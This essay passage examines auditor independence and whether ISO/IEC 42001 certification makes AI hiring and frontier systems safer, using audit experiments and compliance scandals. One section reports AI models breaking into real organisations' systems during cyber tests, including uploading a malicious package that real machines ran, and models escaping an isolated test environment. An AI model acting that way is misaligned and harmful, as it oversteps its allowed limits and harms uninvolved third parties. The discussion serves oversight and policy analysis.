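One of New York's auditors passed hiring tools even when most of the demographic data was missing, and its clients had no reason to complain. Larkfield will also choose and pay the certifier for its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. That certifier still counts as a third party, but independence ordinarily means at least four things, and an auditor can have some without the others.

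### Ownership, payment, advice and method

An auditor has independence of ownership if neither it nor its owners have a stake in the client. Suppose an investment fund owns a fifth of Larkfield and then buys most of the certifier. The auditors who visit Dublin own no shares in Larkfield and may not know that the fund does. But their managing director now answers to people who would lose money if Larkfield failed the audit, so the certifier is no longer independent in this sense, even if the auditors are honest.

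Independence of payment means that the auditor's income does not depend on the result. Ordinary certification does not fully meet this standard, because a disappointed client can hire someone else next time, although a certifier with thousands of clients would lose little income if Larkfield left. The problem is harder when most of the auditor's business comes through a third party. A software vendor might sell Larkfield a €6,000 package that includes the audit, and also refer 80% of the auditor's clients. Larkfield's fee would hardly matter to this auditor, but a reputation for failing the vendor's customers would ruin it. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026), an ethics guide for accountants who write SOC 2 reports, treats heavy reliance on one vendor's referrals as a threat to independence and warns against letting the vendor set the audit fee.

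Independence of advice means that auditors do not judge their own work. This is difficult to determine when the auditor's software also writes the client's policies, because such software can range from an empty form to a full consulting service. If the certifier's software gives Larkfield only blank headings for an AI policy, Larkfield still makes every decision. If the software also proposes a limit of 5 lost jobs in 500 CVs and a manager clicks "accept", the auditor later has to decide whether her own employer's suggestion was good enough. Proposing the limit is consulting, even if a sister company sells the software. A practical test is whether anyone on the auditor's side made a decision that the auditor has to assess.

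Independence of method means that the auditor decides what to examine, when to examine it and what to report. An auditor can lack it even when the client pays nothing. A university laboratory might test Larkfield's CV reader for free, using 200 CVs that Larkfield picked, under a contract that lets Larkfield block publication. The bank should not put much trust in the result. The accountants' guide lists similar problems in contracts with software vendors, such as fixed deadlines, fees for access to evidence, and clauses that forbid the auditor to disparage the vendor.

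### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

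In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system, while the rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
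| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None that affected the auditor | A random 20% of readings, without warning |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Engineering colleges did the re-checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

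To test the accuracy of audits under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges re-check some of its plants near the end of the experiment. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. The auditors had apparently invented readings that would let plants pass without being so low that they attracted attention.

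Plants knew the date of the audit but not the date of the re-check, so some may have polluted less during the audit. This could explain part of the 29%, but it cannot easily explain the fall to about 5%, because plants in the new system also knew the audit dates.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones. The same firm could be lax with one client and careful with another, depending on who chose it, who paid it and who checked its work. This is reason to doubt that accreditation is enough, since an accreditation body examines a certifier's competence and procedures but lets the client choose and pay the certifier.

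Plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The dirtiest plants probably responded most because more honest reports exposed them to the regulator's harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10% when the excess was under half the limit.

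The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but this comparison was not randomized. The experiment also lasted only two years, and plants or auditors might eventually have found ways to corrupt the re-checkers.

The method would work better for some AI audits than for others. A second laboratory can count how many CVs lose a job entry when Larkfield's language model turns them into tables, much as a second engineer can measure smoke. No comparable measurement can show whether Larkfield's managers take their impact assessment seriously.

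### Training, pay and familiarity

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), an observational study by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when a member of the team had audited the same factory before, and when the team was all male or had less training or experience.

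This evidence is weaker on causes than the Gujarat experiment, because nobody assigned the auditors at random. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest, and a factory may have fewer violations on a second visit because it fixed some after the first. But the result on payment points in the same direction as the experiment's. The result on familiarity matters for certification because the same auditor may return to Larkfield for each surveillance audit. By the third visit she knows the engineers, and may accept an explanation that she would have checked on the first.

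### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up that sells compliance-automation software. In December 2025, hundreds of its customers received an anonymous email alleging that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports had been open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. In March 2026, an anonymous group of customers published an analysis of the leaked files. The allegations concern SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certification, and compliance with HIPAA (the American law on health data) and the GDPR (the European law on personal data), but not AI standards.

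*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) says that 493 of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports shared a sentence about security software. Some later accounts call the 493 reports nearly identical. The count alone shows only that they shared some text, but DeepDelver also says that little differed between reports apart from a signature, a short company description and two diagrams.

More seriously, the group says that all 259 of the type 2 reports, which are supposed to show that controls worked over a period, contained the same test conclusions, including one with a missing word. It says some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its own systems. It also says that Delve supplied ready-made evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that nearly all of Delve's customers used the same two audit firms.

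Delve denies this. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports Delve's position that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that customers can choose their auditor. Delve calls its materials standard templates, and its chief executive told customers that the leaked files were drafts. In a video in April, the founders offered free new audits and accused a "malicious actor" of buying the product under false pretences to take company data, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. (WeMoral sells software for whistleblowers and treats the allegations as fact.)

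Templates can explain why reports describe firewalls and passwords in the same words, but they are a poor explanation for identical findings. All 259 type 2 reports state that the company made no significant changes to people, roles or responsibilities during the period. If each company had a 90% chance of making no such change, the probability that none did would be 0.9²⁵⁹, or about one in 700 billion. Even at 99% each, it would be only 7%. Whoever wrote the sentence therefore almost certainly did not check every company.

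That does not prove that an auditor signed it. If the sentence was a placeholder in a draft, a careful auditor would have corrected it before signing. Investigators could settle much of the dispute by comparing the drafts with the final reports and the auditors' notes. An auditor would have a good defence if it had notes from 50 separate investigations rather than 50 copies of the same notes.

Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, asked Delve's founders to leave. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers announced that they were moving to rival platforms.

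The dispute has also reached the courts through lawsuits over a data breach at the recruiting start-up Mercor. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, describes the breach as an attack through the open-source software LiteLLM. ComplianceHub.Wiki lists a federal lawsuit over the breach against Mercor, Delve and Berrie AI. WeMoral reports that a class action filed in Northern California on 21 April names Delve. *Mercor Data Breach*, published by Hausfeld, a law firm for the plaintiffs, describes a case filed in that court on the same day for people whose personal information the breach may have exposed. The claims in these lawsuits are allegations that the sources do not report as court findings.

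The accountants' institute, the AICPA, has responded more visibly than the accreditation bodies. It says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name. It promises to act against members who broke professional standards, and it helps state boards deal with unlicensed firms. It has also changed its advice on peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work, normally every three years. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that looking at a single SOC 2 report is often not enough. Reviewers who see warning signs, such as unreasonably short audits, may compare about five reports and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

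There is little public evidence that the bodies that accredit ISO 27001 certifiers have acted. Probo's *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) accuses them and the AICPA of doing "close to nothing" about audit firms that had been reported repeatedly. Probo has a commercial interest in the complaint because it sells compliance services and competes with vendors like Delve. The letter appeared just after the allegations, so it does not cover what accreditors have done since.

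### What carries over to AI certificates

The allegations against Delve, even if all true, would not show that any ISO/IEC 42001 certificate was false. But many of the same conditions apply to ISO/IEC 42001 certification. A start-up needs a document to win a customer, a software vendor can supply ready-made policies, and the customer often files the certificate without reading any of the supporting documents. Vendors can also easily adapt their ISO/IEC 27001 templates to ISO/IEC 42001 because the two standards are similar.

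Copying should be easier to spot in an AI audit, at least for a reader who sees the documents. Two software companies may have much the same password policy, but Larkfield's impact assessment should discuss career breaks and foreign nursing diplomas. If the assessment would fit a furniture shop's chatbot equally well, whoever wrote it did not consider the applicants. But few people see impact assessments from several companies, and the similarities in the SOC 2 reports became public only because of the leak.

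The rules for accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers cover audit time and forbid consulting for clients, so they would prohibit some of the alleged conduct. But SOC 2 auditors also had independence rules before the Delve case, and such rules are effective only if someone enforces them.

The two markets are also converging. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the accountants' institute has partnered with the company behind AIUC-1 to offer a certification for AI systems and agents. If accountants carry out this work, the institute will have to police a service it also promotes.

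### What could be done about it

Larkfield could not shop for a lenient certifier if an accreditation body assigned one at random. The body would need staff to make the assignments and a list of firms that understand language processing for recruitment, and that list might be very short. A certifier with guaranteed clients also has less reason to work quickly, politely or well, so random assignment works best if someone re-checks the results. If certification is voluntary, companies that dislike random assignment can switch to a scheme without it.

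A pooled fund can pay auditors from a levy on all certified companies. The Gujarat fund paid nearly twice the market price, because the market price was too low for honest work. The main objection is that whoever sets the fee may set it too low, and auditors will then skip work as before. Banks and other buyers could run such a fund, since they are the ones who want accurate reports. But pooling fees does little if Larkfield can still choose its auditor.

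A second team could repeat one audit in five, which would add about €3,000 to the average cost of a €15,000 audit. If an auditor saves €10,000 by skimping and the second team always notices, the penalty has to exceed €50,000 to make skimping unprofitable. Peer review covers far fewer reports. If a firm signs 300 reports a year and reviewers examine five every three years, each report has a 5 in 900 chance of selection, and the penalty would have to exceed €1.8 million. Reviewers who compare five reports may well notice if a firm copies all of them, but they are unlikely to find a single favour to a valued client.

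Re-checks also need consequences. An accountant in Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* recalls that inspectors found deficiencies in 29 of 30 audits by the American firm BF Borgers, but the consequences were minimal for years. Honest auditors object that two competent teams often disagree by chance, especially when they test language models on small samples. The Gujarat bonus dealt with this by averaging the differences over many readings, which tends to cancel out honest errors but not a consistent bias in the client's favor.

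Rotating auditors every few years limits their familiarity with the client and lets a new auditor find what the last one missed. It did not solve the problem in Gujarat, which already barred audit firms from auditing a plant more than three years in a row. A firm that hopes to win the next client still benefits from a reputation for leniency. Rotation also loses what the previous auditor learned about the client. Larkfield's surveillance audit lasts a little over three days, and a new firm might spend two of them learning how the models work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn about a client. Sending a different person from the same firm costs less and addresses personal familiarity, but the firm still has an interest in keeping the client.

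Publishing audits costs little and lets outsiders compare them. Researchers found the faults in New York's bias audits this way, and if SOC 2 reports had been public, anyone could have searched them for copied sentences. But a full report may reveal security weaknesses, trade secrets or personal data. Publication can also make clients more determined to find a lenient auditor, or to hide a bad result, as some New York employers did. A certifier could instead publish a shorter record of the hours worked, the sample sizes, the number of findings and who chose the evidence. Readers could then spot a two-hour audit without learning how Larkfield's software works.

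**Liability.** Courts could make careless auditors pay for the losses they cause, but such claims are hard to prove, and applicants rarely learn that they have one. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'Fast and Easy' Threaten SOC Credibility* (2026) quotes an expert who says that accountants can be liable for false statements others make on their behalf, but only if the accountants endorsed those statements. Liability also leads to insurance premiums and cautious reports full of disclaimers, and it may drive small auditors out of the market.

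A government laboratory has no clients to please, and a non-profit assessor can refuse money from the companies it tests. Taxpayers or donors then have to pay, and the assessor has to compete with AI companies for engineers. Either may still depend on those companies for access to their models. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country also has reasons not to embarrass them, and a non-profit's donors may have invested in them. Public officials can also be careless, as the state comptroller's criticism of New York's consumer department suggests.

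For Larkfield, random assignment with occasional re-audits looks like the best value, and the bank could arrange a small version without waiting for a law. The bank could choose the certifier from a list of five, have Larkfield pay a fixed fee in advance, and commission a second laboratory to repeat one of the tests. Larkfield would still pay, but it could no longer pick the auditor, bargain over the fee or be sure that nobody would check the work.

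### Auditors for frontier developers

These conflicts are harder to manage in audits of the companies that build the most powerful models, because there are so few such companies. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. If a specialist firm's only clients are five developers that pay it equal fees for these audits, losing one would cut its income by a fifth. Assigning auditors at random helps little if only two or three firms have the necessary skills and secure facilities.

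*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that outside auditors get deep, secure access to confidential information and use it to verify developers' claims about safety and security. It defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. These levels mainly address independence of method. A buyer or regulator could see from the level how much freedom the auditor had, which an ordinary certificate does not show.

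Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark take a different approach in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of them. The government would set the outcomes that the private regulators have to achieve, and could withdraw a licence from one that failed. Competition might produce better methods than a ministry could design, but the companies would still choose and pay their regulator. The proposal therefore depends on the government being able to tell when a private regulator is too lenient, which would require re-checks much like those in Gujarat. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that such a system would regulate.)

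Continuous verification creates its own conflict of interest. Auditors who spend a year in a developer's offices will understand its systems far better than auditors who visit for a week, but they will also get to know the engineers and may hope to work there. Short, Toffel and Hugill's findings on repeat visits suggest that such auditors would report fewer problems. An auditing firm could rotate its auditors to another client every year or two and bar them from taking a job with a developer soon after auditing it, but both rules would make it harder to recruit people who understand frontier models.

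## Whether conforming to a standard makes AI safer

The bank asked Larkfield for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If it wants the certificate as evidence that fewer qualified applicants will lose interviews, four things have to be true:

1. Meeting the standard's requirements reduces the harm.
2. The audit detects companies that do not meet them.
3. The certificate covers the system the bank relies on.
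4. That system stays the same after the audit.

The argument that certification makes AI safer can be weak even if each of its premises is fairly likely. As an invented example, suppose that meeting a standard's requirements would cut the number of wrongly rejected applicants by 30%. Suppose also that 80% of certified companies meet the requirements, that the certificate covers the product in 70% of purchases, and that the product has changed little since the audit in 75% of purchases. If these three conditions are independent, and the certificate makes no difference unless all of them hold, the expected reduction is 30% × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about 13%.

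The small samples in certification audits, the faults in New York's bias audits and the false readings in Gujarat are reasons to doubt the second premise. The fourth premise is doubtful for any product like Larkfield's, whose supplier changed the language model four times in a year.

### Workplace injuries

No well-known study has measured whether companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 or any other AI standard do less harm than similar uncertified companies. The best evidence on the first premise comes from older standards, most of which also cover management systems.

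OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing health and safety at work and the basis for today's ISO 45001. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined 1995 to 2016 records from some of the world's largest certifiers with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

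The effect of certification on safety is difficult to estimate because careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate. In this study, the workplaces that chose certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how the two groups changed over time.

Suppose annual injuries fall from 50 to 36 at certified warehouses and from 50 to 45 at matched uncertified warehouses. Injuries are then at 72% of their old level in the first group and 90% in the second, so the estimated effect of certification is a 20% reduction (0.72/0.90 = 0.80). If injuries at uncertified warehouses in general fell from 60 to 54, comparing only the final numbers (36 and 54) would give an estimated reduction of 33%.

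Matching cannot remove every difference between certified and uncertified workplaces. A new manager who cares about safety might apply for the certificate and replace the old forklifts in the same year, and the comparison would then attribute any safety gain from the new forklifts to the certificate. BSI's *Prioritizing people*, which puts the sample at roughly 300 certified workplaces, says the research could "conclusively prove" that such a standard works. That claim is too strong for a study that did not assign certificates at random, and BSI has a financial interest in the result because it sells them.

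A Spanish study, *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019), found less favorable results in a government survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 were certified.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The only statistically significant difference was in fatal accidents, for which the certified firms' rate was nearly 13 times as high. Certification is unlikely to have caused these deaths. The averages combine all sectors, and certification was more common in sectors with more accidents, which may explain the difference.

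The American and Spanish results are compatible, because dangerous industries may seek certificates more often than safe ones, while within each industry the safer firms are more likely to get them. Smaller studies also conflict. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite a study of 149 Spanish firms that found fewer accidents after certification, and a study of six companies in Iran that found no significant effect.

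### Quality and pollution

ISO 9001 shares its template with ISO/IEC 42001 but is about quality, not safety. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examines a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business than the others. Sales, employment and average pay also grew faster at the adopters that survived. In the working-paper version, injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but total injury costs did not.

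The companies did well commercially, but their workers' safety improved little. This matters for ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a company choose many of its own objectives. If Larkfield's managers concentrate on satisfying recruiters, they may succeed without helping the women with career breaks.

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is a closer comparison in one respect, because pollution mostly harms people outside the company, as Larkfield's errors do. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) analysed more than 3,000 US facilities that were major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even though ISO 14001 has weak monitoring and penalties (the "weak sword" of the title). *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, also by Potoski and Prakash, found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance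 with government regulations in a study of about 3,700 facilities.

Other studies of ISO 14001 have found mixed results. The facilities in the first study were also regulated under the Clean Air Act, so it cannot show what certification would achieve without regulatory oversight. Larkfield is in that position until its duties under the AI Act begin in December 2027, apart from whatever equality and data protection law already require.

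### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme launched in 2014, has the largest claimed effect of any certificate of this general kind. It consists of basic technical controls, such as firewalls, in five areas. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* describes the lower of its two levels as a verified self-assessment.

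Cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that organisations certified under the scheme were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, and offered this as proof that it works. According to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the figure comes from the insurer that provides the free cyber insurance included with certification. An earlier figure of 80% came from comparing certified organisations with others that had the same policy but no certificate, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024).

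Holding the policy constant is sensible, but it does not make the two groups equally careful. The Record reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, about 0.6%, had a certificate in February 2024. Such a small group of volunteers is likely to be unusual. Suppose 25 in 1,000 ordinary firms make a claim each year, but only 5 in 1,000 of the firms that choose certification would make one without it. If certification reduces that to 2 in 1,000, certified firms will make 92% fewer claims than ordinary firms, even though certification reduced their claims by only 60%.

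A 60% reduction would still be excellent. The scheme could plausibly work, since a firewall stops some attacks whatever the owner's motives for installing it. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* now credits the reduction to organisations with the "controls in place", which fits this explanation. But every organisation certified under Cyber Essentials has to deal with the same five areas, while a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 chooses its controls and sets its own limits. Cyber Essentials is therefore better evidence for a fixed list of technical measures, like parts of ETSI's standard, than for an AI management system.

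### How to study an AI standard

The older studies make it reasonable to expect that ISO/IEC 42001 does some good on average, but how much is a guess. Standards may work unusually well against workplace injuries, because injuries are visible, cost the employer money and end up in official records. By contrast, applicants assessed by an AI system rarely learn of its errors.

The main obstacle to a study is that researchers have no equivalent of the injury records used in the OHSAS 18001 study. There are probably enough certified companies, since there are likely hundreds already and that study had about 300 certified workplaces. For hiring software, researchers could create equivalent records by running the same 500 CVs through 50 products before and after their makers got certified, and through 50 similar products whose makers did not. Better still, a government could offer to pay for certification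 and choose the companies by lottery, which would deal with the problem that careful firms are more likely to seek certification.

The 20% reduction in injuries is an average over all the certified workplaces, some of which may have improved a great deal and others not at all. Even with an excellent average, the bank would not know whether conforming to the standard had helped in Larkfield's case.

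### Certified companies whose models broke into outside systems

The third premise fails if, for example, the bank also uses Larkfield's scheduling agent and the certificate names only the ranking software. Certificates vary in scope. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* says the company's ISO/IEC 42001 management system covers both its consumer and business AI products and models, while its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers a narrower group of services. The software company ServiceNow limits its certificate to the management system behind one product family, ServiceNow AI.

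Anthropic announced on 13 January 2025 that Schellman had issued it an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate (Anthropic, 2025). The company called this independent validation of its framework for managing risk, and listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements.

Eighteen months later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, had left the connection open.

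Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed.

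In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their makers intend. By September, it had changed its mind. It found that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and admitted that its checks before release had not warned of misbehaviour this severe.

Anthropic's announcement does not state the certificate's scope, so it does not show whether the certificate covered these tests. An Anthropic support page lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) names the standard but gives no scope. To find out, a customer would have to read the certificate, which Anthropic offers through its Trust Center, and might still have to ask whether "development"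 includes tests that another company runs.

The certificate was evidence about the tests only if they were within its scope. If they were, the incidents count more against the standard, because part of the cause was an ordinary management failure. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its partner about internet access. Annex A has a group of controls on dividing responsibilities with suppliers, so an auditor could have asked who confirms that the test machines are offline and where they record it. Either nobody asked, or the answer seemed adequate, or the process looked fine on paper and failed in practice.

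The incidents do not show that ISO/IEC 42001 is useless. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's first review, and nobody knows how many there would have been if the company had never sought certification. OpenAI, which also has an ISO/IEC 42001 system, disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Incidents at two certified companies are not enough to establish a failure rate. Companies that run many dangerous tests, search their records and publish what they find will also look worse than companies that do none of this.

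The incidents do show that a certified company's models can attack strangers. No clause of ISO/IEC 42001 promises that they will not, but a reader of the announcement could understandably assume that someone had checked for this.

They also show that the third premise depends on who relies on the certificate. The models in these tests ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic later tested the safeguards of one such product, Claude Fable 5, and found that they would have blocked the three main incidents. So a business customer may have been right to see the certificate as a good sign about the product it bought. But the organisations whose systems the models entered had bought nothing and had no reason to read a certificate, much like Larkfield's applicants.

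Anthropic's response is the sort of correction that clause 10 calls for. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment when it needed several layers of defence. Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, but this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to confirm that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, state the limits in every prompt and monitor the model in real time. An auditor could check all three, but OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, and Anthropic has not credited an internal audit or a visit from its certifier in anything it has published.

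### Do general standards miss the worst risks?

ISO/IEC 42001 applies equally to Larkfield and to a company whose next model might help someone make a biological weapon. Critics think such a general standard is a poor guide to the severe risks of frontier models, which also include large cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI.

ISO/IEC 42001 allows a frontier developer to assess these risks, and a developer that ignored them would struggle to defend its impact assessment, which has to consider effects on societies. But the standard does not list dangerous capabilities to test for or set a level of capability that should stop a release. The company makes those decisions, just as Larkfield set its own limit of 5 lost jobs in 500 CVs, although a bad choice by a frontier developer would have far worse consequences.

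Another problem is that management systems improve by learning from mistakes. Larkfield can find missing diplomas, correct the cause and test again because each mistake is small, but nobody can plan to learn from a catastrophe this way. The studies of older standards do not help much here because they mostly measure common harms, and a company can get better at preventing common accidents without getting better at preventing disasters. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a review panel found that the company had mistaken falling personal injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe from such events.

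One reply is to adapt the general documents. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have written a profile of the NIST framework for developers of general-purpose models. NIST leaves risk tolerance to the user, but the researchers advise developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk. They also add guidance on testing for dangerous capabilities. The profile covers the missing subject matter, but it is still guidance, so developers can adopt only the parts they like.

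The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further in its chapter on safety and security, which is for providers of the most capable models. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also decide in advance which levels of risk are acceptable, and in many cases bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission can enforce the legal duties behind the code. Providers still propose their own levels of acceptable risk, so a regulator may have to argue about whether they are strict enough.

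Companies' own safety frameworks are the most specific, because in them a developer names a capability, sets a threshold and states what it will do when a model reaches it. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as one measure among several, alongside pre-release testing and research on emerging risks. The weakness of company frameworks is that the developer writes them, judges whether a model has crossed the threshold and can change both the framework and the threshold.

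Customers can learn more from an outside review than from a certificate, which a company either has or does not have. For example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's conclusions about AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

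These reviews also have limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. For the later review of automated research, METR had extensive non-public data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. This arrangement is better, but it depends on terms that Anthropic agreed to and might not offer again.

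The critics are right that a general certificate is little evidence about catastrophic risk, but ordinary management still matters for frontier AI. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, and checking for an internet connection doesn't require a theory of superhuman AI.

### Benefits that don't appear in the statistics

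Some benefits of a standard, such as the time saved by a shared vocabulary, would be hard to detect in any study of outcomes. When the bank asks for Larkfield's statement of applicability, both sides know which document the bank means. A new engineer can find the impact assessment without asking who wrote it.

Records help when something goes wrong. Anthropic could look for break-ins months after they happened because it had kept the transcripts, and it searched about 481 million of them. It is unclear whether it would have kept them without a certificate. At Larkfield, an engineer with a complete change log could identify which applicants a faulty version had ranked, and the company could ask employers to review those applicants again.

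A standard can also give employees who are worried about safety more leverage. Suppose a sales manager wants to release a new model before an engineer has finished the impact assessment. The manager can easily overrule an engineer who only says, "I don't feel comfortable," but will find it harder to ignore one who says, "We will get a major nonconformity and may lose the certificate the bank asked for." This works only if the engineer believes that the auditor would notice the unfinished assessment.

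Kate Field of BSI argues that companies benefit from the improvement that certification encourages and from an auditor's fresh perspective, not from the certificate itself. If so, companies that want only the certificate will gain the least. Some have commercial reasons to want one. In the survey that CyberSmart cites, 69% of respondents said Cyber Essentials had made them more competitive, but that result doesn't show whether it made them safer.

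### How a certificate could make things worse

The most serious danger is that certification can make users trust a product too much. Suppose Larkfield's software wrongly omits a diploma for 10 in 1,000 applicants, and the bank's recruiters catch half of these errors by reading some of the original CVs, so 5 applicants are harmed. Certification prompts Larkfield to cut the errors by 20%, to 8. But the recruiters now trust the software and stop reading the CVs, so all 8 applicants are harmed, 3 more than before the software improved.

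Preparing for an audit also takes time from other work. Larkfield has still not tested whether its model marks women down for part-time work. If the only engineer who could run that test spends six weeks writing procedures, applicants may be worse off for a while. The delay will have been worth it if the procedures ensure that such tests happen every quarter, but not if they only describe what the company already does.

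Large companies can afford these costs more easily. At €15,000, a careful audit costs Larkfield €250 for each of its 60 employees. A company with 6,000 employees might pay €100,000, or about €17 each. A three-person start-up with a fairer ranking model may be unable to pay, and if the bank accepts only certified suppliers, the bank's applicants will never benefit from that model. The bank could avoid this by letting small suppliers take a test on 500 CVs instead, and it would also learn more about the product that way.
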